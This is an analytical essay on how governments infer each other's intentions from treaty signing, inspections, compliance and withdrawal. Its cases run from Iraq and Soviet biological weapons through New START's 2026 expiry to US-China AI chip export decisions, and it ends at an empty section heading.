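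When a government hides some of its conduct, outsiders don't see a fair sample of what it does. In 1995 American satellites spotted India preparing a nuclear test, and India called it off after American protests. Before the tests of May 1998, Indian engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back in the same place each morning, and American intelligence gave no warning. The party that had just come to power had promised in its manifesto to give India nuclear weapons, so its words were a better guide than its visible conduct.

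A government can also stage its conduct to mislead observers. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* notes that behaviour may serve hidden strategic aims, and that one of a person's preferences may be to conceal the others. The Soviet Union is usually said to have flown the same few heavy bombers past the crowd more than once at an air show in July 1955. American analysts soon expected it to have hundreds of these aircraft, most of which it never built.

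Finally, even a real preference may not last, because what an actor wants can change with its power. In the 1960s China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. By the time it joined in 1992, it was an established nuclear power with its own reasons to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. In other cases an actor's aims stay the same, and only its chances of achieving them improve. Yarhi-Milo calls a state *opportunistic* if it would like more power but doesn't pursue it while it seems likely to lose a lot by trying. As long as such a state is weak, it behaves much like one that is satisfied with what it has.

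### Iraq under sanctions, 1991–2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its work on nuclear weapons, and missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Sanctions that cut off most of its oil exports would remain until it complied. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, and by common estimates the sanctions cost it well over $100 billion in oil revenue.

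Many analysts applied revealed preference to Saddam Hussein's conduct. He could have escaped the sanctions by disarming openly, they reasoned, so he must still have weapons that he valued more than the money Iraq was losing. Iraq's record made the argument easy to believe. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and until 1995 it had denied ever producing biological weapons. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had both chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

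The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the team saw no credible sign that it had started making them again. The nuclear programme had also ended in 1991. The analysts had been wrong about Iraq's weapons but right about Saddam's intentions, since the team concluded that he wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

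Why would a government without the weapons put up with sanctions meant to remove them? There are several plausible reasons:

- Saddam may have wanted Iran, and opponents at home, to think he was still armed. The Survey Group emphasised his fear of Iran, and he told an FBI interviewer much the same after his capture.
- He had reason to doubt that disarming would end the sanctions. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that they should be lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations.
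- Admitting what Iraq had destroyed meant admitting that it had lied. It had also destroyed much of the material without inspectors present or proper records, so it could not easily prove its case.
- Inspectors threatened his personal security, because what they learned about his palaces and guards could help someone to kill him.
- Ordinary Iraqis bore most of the hardship, while the leadership made money from smuggling.

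Historians still disagree about how much each mattered. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on captured Iraqi records, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Saddam was deliberately bluffing Iran. She stresses the fear of punishment for past cheating and the difficulty of getting subordinates to cooperate with inspectors.

The analysts mainly misjudged how likely a disarmed Iraq was to behave as Iraq did. Suppose an analyst began with a 60% probability that Iraq had the weapons, and thought an armed Iraq had a 90% chance of enduring the sanctions and a disarmed Iraq only a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and seeing Iraq endure the sanctions raises her estimate to about 93%. If, for the reasons above, she raises the 10% figure to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and her estimate rises to only 69%. Robert Jervis, who studied the failure afterwards, thought the inference was plausible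 but that the agencies should have been much less certain of it.

They had also misjudged how Saddam saw his options. They assumed he was choosing between keeping weapons under sanctions and giving them up to end the sanctions. If he believed the sanctions would continue whatever he did, he was not giving up oil revenue to keep weapons, and the lost revenue does not show that he valued them at least that much.

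### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues more generally, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014–15), that great powers can't be confident about each other's present intentions, and still less about future ones. A state's intentions are in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide them. Outsiders can see things such as its form of government, weapons and treaties, but these are compatible with both peaceful and aggressive aims. A state may arm heavily because it is frightened, or show restraint only because it is waiting for a better moment to act aggressively. Even sincere leaders may change their minds or lose office. In a later book, Rosato examines cases from Bismarck's Germany to the end of the Cold War, and argues that great powers stayed uncertain about each other even in periods historians remember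 as friendly.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd were among those who replied to Rosato. Glaser objects that states don't need the near certainty Rosato demands. They can adjust their policies as their confidence rises or falls, and conduct can change that confidence. In a 1997 article that Yarhi-Milo quotes, Glaser argued that a military build-up can convince an adversary that a state is "inherently more dangerous than it had previously believed". If building more weapons than defence requires would raise suspicion, choosing not to build them should lower it at least a little.

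Kydd relies on the theory of costly signals that he applied to the Soviet cuts of 1987–88. In his models, a state cooperates once it is confident enough that the other side is trustworthy, and the confidence it needs depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose A now likes mutual restraint best and values it at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2 and limiting alone at 1. If A thinks B will limit with probability *p*, limiting is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing 2 + *p*, so A should limit once *p* is above 50%.

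But the threshold depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. If limiting alone would be a disaster worth −7 to A instead of 1, A should limit only if *p* is above 90%. Rosato's position is strongest in cases like this, where even a small chance of being wrong is intolerable. Glaser and Kydd are more persuasive where a mistake would be survivable, and good verification makes more mistakes survivable because it gives early warning. Rosato's argument is also weaker when applied to the narrower judgements that arms control requires. It is much easier to judge whether China would keep to a particular limit for the next five years than whether its intentions are benign.

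More recent work on signalling accepts some of Rosato's pessimism. Yoder's reasons why reassurance is harder than coercion, for instance, explain why friendly acts often persuade nobody, but also suggest when they might. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They found that the Americans most likely to be reassured by costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, and that the signals pushed opinions further apart. In the simple theory, a signal's effect depends on its cost to the sender, but in these experiments it also depended on the observer.

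### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In 2011 Hriar Cabayan, a Pentagon official, wrote in the foreword to Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* that almost everyone agreed intent was essential, yet no coherent body of research on it existed. Two years later Yarhi-Milo published a study of how governments had tried to judge intent, based on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. It covered American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

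She compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. If costly-signalling theory is right, their views should change when the adversary joins a binding institution, intervenes abroad or withdraws from an intervention, or signs an arms control treaty. If governments judge intentions by military power, their views should change when the adversary's forces grow or shrink. Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, predicts that leaders and intelligence services will rely on different evidence from each other. She checked whether assessments changed when each explanation predicted they would, and whether the reasons officials gave at the time fit that explanation.

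The selective attention thesis fitted best. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and to information that was significant under their own theories. Intelligence services concentrated on military forces. They had spent years counting missiles and divisions, which are easier to observe than plans, and they used that expertise to answer questions about intentions.

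In the late 1970s, American analysts calculated that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. Carter's senior advisers argued more about the 26 Soviet interventions abroad between 1975 and 1980 than about this calculation, and they disagreed about what the interventions meant. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw a pattern of expansion in the Horn of Africa, where the Soviet Union intervened directly in Ethiopia in 1978, while Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, was more inclined to see a response to local opportunities. Reagan's view of Soviet intentions, by contrast, softened as he got to know Gorbachev.

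Prior beliefs help explain why people read the same act differently. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to dismiss a reassuring act as a trick or a response to economic trouble, while less hawkish colleagues accept it as sincere. In a simple Bayesian account, good evidence should move everyone at least slightly, whatever they believed before, but Yarhi-Milo allows that some leaders don't move at all.

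Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, and all three of her cases concern democracies judging dictatorships. But the evidence leaders find most vivid can mislead them. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking Hitler would keep his word. Counting weapons can also mislead, because states that would accept a limit and states that would not may both be building them. A government that wants to show it would accept a limit may need to convince a rival's leader in person and also give the rival's analysts evidence they can count.

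## What signing, inspection and compliance each reveal

Outsiders can watch whether a state signs a treaty, ratifies it, lets inspectors in, destroys weapons, obeys limits that have become inconvenient, or leaves. Each act is evidence of good or bad faith only if willing and unwilling states would be likely to act differently.

### Signing and ratifying

An unwilling state will usually sign a treaty it can break without anyone noticing, particularly if refusing would look bad. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all signed on the first day.

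The Soviet government then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made vaccines and other civilian products. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and at its height it employed about 30,000 people, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

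Western governments suspected the programme existed, but they learned its scale from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, so signing required the United States to give up very little. The Soviet Union could sign and keep its weapons program because the treaty had no routine inspections. If states that intend to comply and states that intend to cheat are both sure to sign, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a signature is no evidence of which kind a state is.

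It is less clear what Soviet officials would have accepted if they had trusted the Americans. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections in the 1970s might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they might also have removed one reason for it.

Ratification adds information only where somebody could have refused it. An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so ratification suggests that a treaty has support beyond the president's own party. The Soviet legislature approved whatever the leadership wanted, and the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while Biopreparat was growing. Failure to ratify also does not show that a state will break a treaty's terms. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive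 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, but *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) notes that the United States has complied with it ever since.

### Why an honest state might keep inspectors out

In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. A suspicious observer might have concluded that the United States had weapons to hide.

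Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why that conclusion may be wrong. In their model, state B could secretly arm, and state A offers it concessions not to. B may open itself to monitoring so that A can check. Write τ for the chance that A catches B if B cheats. A deal must meet two conditions:

- Transparency: τ must be high enough that B does better by complying than by cheating.
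- Security: monitoring must not reveal so much that A does better by attacking B, or out-arming it, than by keeping the deal.

These conditions can conflict because inspectors who are looking for banned missiles also see whatever else is on the base.

A simplified version shows how a deal can become impossible. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100. If B cheats, it ends up with 80 if A misses it and 40 if A catches it, so cheating is worth 80 − 40τ on average. A conflict would be worth 35 to A if it had no inspectors in B, and 65 if they had seen everything, or 35 + 30τ in general. Both sides keep the deal only if

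B's share ≥ 80 − 40τ

A's share ≥ 35 + 30τ.

With an equal split, B complies only if τ is at least 0.75, and A complies only if τ is at most 0.5. No other split gets both to comply, because their minimum shares add up to 115 − 10τ, which is at least 105 even with perfect monitoring, and only 100 is available.

An inspection method that revealed fewer secrets could make the deal possible. If such a method raised A's value from conflict only to 35 + 10τ, an equal split would work at any τ of 0.75 or more. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave A no military advantage, some deal would always be possible, no matter how tempted B was to cheat.

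By one account, no level of monitoring could have satisfied both the United States and Iraq in the 1990s. Washington would have trusted only very intrusive inspections, and these would also have helped it to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while it was helping his opponents. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sensitive places such as that office and his palaces.

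Britain had a different reason to refuse inspectors in the early 1930s, when governments were discussing limits on armies and air forces. It wanted to hide how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. He said this privately to colleagues, so, like Tokyo's secret cables in 1921, it is better evidence than a speech.

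The agreements that governments did reach also fit the theory. The naval treaties between the wars needed no inspectors because spies could see battleships under construction. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites made missile silos easier to count. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States decided it could not accept its own proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere".

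The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, and a cheating state would also object that inspections expose its secrets. Still, they show that honest states sometimes have good reasons to refuse inspections. In an online appendix, they add that a state may shut inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone already knows it is arming.

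A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating when honest states often refuse too, just as the fact that Iraq endured sanctions was weak evidence that it had banned weapons. An analyst could learn more by proposing an inspection that protects the state's other secrets, because an honest state would then have less reason to refuse but a cheating state would still have strong reasons to.

### Destroying weapons

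A state that is unwilling to disarm can also destroy weapons if it can spare them or has declared only some of them. Under the 2013 deal that followed President Obama's threat of air strikes, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2017 international investigators concluded that its government had used sarin that April in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The handover showed that Syria would give up most of its stock to avoid air strikes, but not that it would give up chemical weapons altogether.

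After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its six nuclear weapons, it let international inspectors examine the programme's sites and records. This access was better evidence of disarmament than the announcement, because a government that had secretly kept a weapon would have been much more reluctant to allow it.

### Complying when compliance hurts

Most states obey most of the treaties they sign. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may show only that states sign treaties requiring what they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's *depth* by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one. If a treaty caps missiles at 1,000, a state that had planned to build 900 gives up nothing by complying, while one that had planned 1,500 gives up 500. An outsider sees only that both comply. The 1971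 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed has an excellent compliance record, but neither superpower had serious plans to put them there.

The best-known attempt to measure this *selection problem* concerns a monetary agreement. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these governments were less likely than others to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for differences in their economies, and concluded that the commitment had changed their behaviour.

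Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments already inclined to keep payments free were probably more likely to sign, for reasons that economic data don't capture. When she used a statistical model designed to correct for those reasons, signing seemed to have little effect of its own. In her terms, the treaty mostly *screened* governments instead of *constraining* them.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can do both. They objected that von Stein's method depended on strong statistical assumptions, so they instead compared governments that had signed with similar ones that hadn't, and still found an effect. But this matching works only on characteristics researchers can observe, so it doesn't fully answer von Stein's objection. Her correction, in turn, is reliable only if its assumptions hold.

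A treaty that screens out governments unlikely to comply helps an observer judge a government's type, even if it constrains nobody. If von Stein is right, accepting the IMF's Article VIII reveals a good deal about a government. The Biological Weapons Convention neither screened out the Soviet Union nor constrained it. One likely reason for the difference is that IMF staff and foreign traders notice restrictions on payments, so a government that intends to impose them has less to gain by signing.

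Compliance is more informative when it requires a state to give up something it values. For years, while a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland obeyed the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine in 2022 made mines more valuable to them, and in 2025 all five gave notice that they would leave. Their earlier compliance had shown that they would do without mines while an invasion seemed unlikely, but not that they would do so once they feared one.

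### Leaving, and the end of New START

A state that intends to cheat may prefer to stay in a treaty, since leaving would alert the other members. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas the five countries that left the landmine treaty announced it first. Leaving therefore shows that a state no longer accepts a limit, but a state that stays may still be cheating.

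New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side to deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and to carry out up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now expected to inspect Russian defence sites. The next month, Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023) reported that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces.

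Putin gave up little by promising to keep to the numerical limits, because no inspector could check whether Russia did. Russia might have shut inspectors out during a war whether or not it was cheating. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might at times have exceeded it by a small number.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Dodge thinks this would have bound the United States while Russia went on ignoring the limits. The State Department's report suggests that "ignoring" is too strong, but the offer was still weak evidence of good faith. It would not have brought inspectors back, and Russia had a reason to make it even if it wanted no lasting limits, since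 it would have stopped the United States from loading spare warheads onto its missiles. The United States had about 1,930 spare warheads in storage, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate reported in Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026) ("US nuclear arsenal in February 2026 estimated at 3,700 warheads"). Washington could have learned more by accepting the offer on condition that Russia resumed sharing data.

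New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 3 March the US Air Force test-launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile with two re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads (Defense Daily, *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*). The Air Force had flown a similar test in November 2024, when the treaty was still in force, so the March test was not necessarily a response to the treaty's end. It looked like one because deployed Minutemen had carried only one re-entry vehicle since 2014.

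The number of deployed warheads is better evidence than a test. Interfax reported an estimate that the United States had about 1,370 warheads on strategic missiles in February. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so the American total was roughly 100 below the limit. At that point the treaty required little that the United States would not have done anyway. That would change if the United States adopted the proposal for about 2,400 deployed warheads in the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026).

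Each government has blamed the other. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva accused Washington of wanting to use its capacity to expand. President Trump has said he wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") cited a source saying that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

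By October the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, also said that Russia could not overlook the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* ("Russia warns of a dangerous gap in control"). Washington and Moscow therefore both want to bring in countries they don't control. China has little reason to agree, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A government that feared China's build-up would insist on including China, but so might one that wanted a respectable excuse for having no limits.

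Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, so all three could have signed it whatever they intended.

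### The dispute over arms control's record

Dodge wrote her study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. She argues that treaties mainly restrain the United States and its allies, because democracies keep them while authoritarian states break them when compliance becomes inconvenient.

German warships of the 1930s are among Dodge's best evidence. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was almost 45% heavier than its official 10,000 tons. A British naval planner who had helped negotiate the Anglo-German naval agreement said the main safeguard was the signatories' good faith. The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence estimates, and did not fully accept the *Bismarck*'s true size until 17 months after the British sank it. Dodge thinks governments that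 have invested political capital in a treaty are always reluctant to see violations. The Allies had almost unlimited access to Germany in the first years after the First World War but still did little about its cheating.

Coe and Vaynman view the naval treaties more favorably, crediting them with reducing spending on large warships for over a decade. They accept that spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, though the *Hipper*'s excess was not small. Counting violations can't show whether the treaties restrained navies, because a navy that exceeded a limit by 19% might have exceeded that figure by far more without a treaty.

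Defenders of arms control point out that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, from which each learned things about the other's forces that it would otherwise have had to guess. Sceptics reply that arsenals shrank because the Cold War ended, and that the treaties merely recorded the reductions.

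Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this same selection problem in a 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They adjusted for each state's general inclination to join treaties and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the fall in warheads, although a government's private wish for a bomb is the kind of hidden factor that worried von Stein.

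Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties of the usual kind. Cheating alone doesn't establish this, because without a treaty rivals could build the same weapons openly and the United States would lose its inspections. Her narrower proposal is easier to defend: Congress should make each administration say how it would respond to violations when it presents a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reached a similar conclusion from their theory, since states gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, which therefore needs a stronger punishment.

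## What the United States and China have accepted and refused on AI

The United States and China build the most advanced AI systems. No treaty limits AI, so an analyst has to judge the two countries by what their governments say, by a long series of decisions about computer chips, and by what President Trump and President Xi agreed at three meetings in 2026.

### What each government says

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for a global framework based on consensus, and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems that would keep AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes his speech in a collection of statements. The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone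 from building superintelligence for now. None of the official statements in the memo contains a call for countries to slow down. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest in January 2025, when he warned against "reckless competition among countries".

Trump has been less consistent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

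These statements don't necessarily conflict. Trump may reject rules written by an international body and still accept some that he negotiates directly with Xi. His remark about trillions of dollars is also unusual because he names a cost he says he wouldn't accept. But a president who would accept it might say the same thing to get better terms.

China prefers to negotiate AI rules at the United Nations, where it can endorse a global framework with little risk of having to live under one as long as Washington refuses to join. Its proposals also help it win diplomatic support. Chinese commentators highlighted the AI partnerships that China formed with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, around the July conference, according to Asia Times (2026). So even a Chinese government that would reject every binding limit would have good reasons to give Xi's speech.

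China's domestic rules are better evidence of what it will accept than its speeches, because Chinese companies have to follow the rules. Over four years China has built the world's most detailed system of AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models, as Sheehan (2026) describes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. But the early rules mainly protected the government's control of online information, and Sheehan thinks the system hasn't slowed innovation dramatically. So the rules show that Beijing is willing to regulate its own companies, but not that it would give up more powerful models.

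### The H20

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. The United States has sharply restricted China's access to them since October 2022. In late 2023 Nvidia introduced the H20, a chip with little enough raw computing power to be sold legally in China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the H20 as poorly suited to training large models but good at running finished ones.

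On 9 April 2025, the day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was in return for rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be no such exchange, but officials now claimed they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip.

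If Lutnick was right, the administration valued getting the magnets more than keeping H20s out of China. That sets an upper limit on what it would give up to slow Chinese AI by this means. The limit holds even if the officials were only making a retreat look planned, because they did lift the ban.

China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. Over the following weeks, officials reportedly pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

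### The H200

On 8 December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the US government takes 25% of the revenue, and conditions added in January 2026 require an outside laboratory to test the chips and limit China to half as many as American customers buy. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip but more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

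Early that January, the press reported that Beijing had asked some companies to halt their H200 orders. Later that month, Beijing cleared three of them, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy about 400,000 H200s. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, the chips would cost $10.8 billion, of which the US government would collect $2.7 billion. The chips would have at least as much computing power as 2.4 million H20s.

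When Wang and Delach wrote, the three companies had not yet turned their permission into purchase orders. Beijing had attached restrictive terms and was considering making buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with every H200. By February the US State Department was also holding up licences while it pushed for tighter rules and a security review. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave no figure, and critics were attacking his government for selling chips to China at all, so he had a reason to stress how few chips had gone there.

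It is odd for a government that says it must stay ahead in AI to sell its rival such a chip. The administration may value its lead but be willing to trade some of it for money, or it may think sales protect the lead. Lutnick said the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which would leave Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, with fewer customers. An official who believed that could approve the H200 without giving up anything he cared about. So the sale doesn't show how much the administration values its lead unless we know what it expected the sale to do.

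### Why China buys so few

Analysts have several explanations for China's restraint:

- *Industrial policy.* Every H200 that Alibaba buys is an order that Huawei doesn't get. Wang and Delach report that Beijing is supporting its chipmakers with as much as $70 billion.
- *Fear of dependence.* Washington cut off the H20 without warning and could do the same with the H200. Developers who build on Nvidia's software, CUDA, also find it expensive to switch to another company's chips.
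- *Bargaining.* Rhodium Group points out that if Washington loosens its controls whenever Chinese chips improve, progress at home has the added benefit of forcing further concessions. Turning down the H200 might bring an offer of something newer.
- *Little urgency.* Chinese leaders may not expect advanced AI to decide very much soon, and so may be content to wait for their own chips.

The last explanation matters most for an AI agreement, because leaders who felt little urgency would lose little by accepting a limit on large training runs. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. Beijing let its leading AI companies order 400,000 foreign chips when it could have allowed none. Chinese companies have also rented so much computing power abroad that Washington wrote a rule against it. Perhaps only the companies are in a hurry, but the leadership did approve their chip orders.

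Different American offers would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | If Washington guaranteed H200 supplies for several years | If Washington offered a newer chip with no guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Few orders | Few orders |
| Fear of dependence | More orders | Few orders |
| Bargaining | Few orders while a better offer seemed possible | More orders |
| Little urgency | Few orders | Few orders |

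Beijing would respond to both offers in the same way whether its motive was industrial policy or a lack of urgency, so an analyst would have to look at spending inside China to tell the two apart. A government in no hurry wouldn't pay heavily to expand Huawei's production, so the $70 billion suggests that Beijing is in a hurry. A supply guarantee would be hard to believe because the next US administration could cancel it, so if Beijing kept refusing, fear of dependence could still be the reason. All of these explanations may be partly true, and different Chinese officials may have different motives.

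None of these reasons concerns the dangers of AI. China would have them whether or not it would accept a verified limit on AI, so the small number of orders is almost no evidence of whether it would. The number does affect whether an agreement would work, because outsiders can count imported chips more easily than chips a country makes itself.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in Malaysia or elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export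 rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre that starts using them for Chinese customers on that scale, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, though American companies there are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

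Officials will judge applications case by case, so this is not a ban (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The same rule loosened some controls. It rescinded a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced, which removed a control on exporting AI model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a user needs to run the model (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

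The United States risked Chinese retaliation by issuing the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and the trade truce had a deadline of 10 January. The administration must have thought the rule was worth that risk, though it may have judged that the risk was small because Xi was eager to keep relations calm.

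The rule fits poorly with the H200 decision. Washington is willing to let three companies inside China receive 400,000 H200s, but it requires a special licence before Chinese companies can rent the equivalent of 750 abroad. The US government gets a quarter of the revenue from sales inside China and nothing from rentals. Different officials also shaped the two policies. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Lutnick, who runs that department, had favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent at the Treasury was more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The rule also followed public alarm about smuggled chips and predictions that Congress would investigate (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).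 The apparent reversal within a year may therefore reflect only which officials were winning the argument.

American chip controls show that Washington wants to stay ahead of China while there is no agreement, but they don't show whether it would accept a limit that bound both countries.

The rule creates an unusual test of how much China will give up for self-reliance. Companies that lose their rented chips will have to order H200s, use Chinese chips, or do without. If Beijing lets H200 orders rise in early 2027, it needs computing power more than its earlier restraint suggested. If it still holds orders down, it will have shown that it is willing to give up more for self-reliance than its earlier restraint showed.

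### The dialogue and the incident channel

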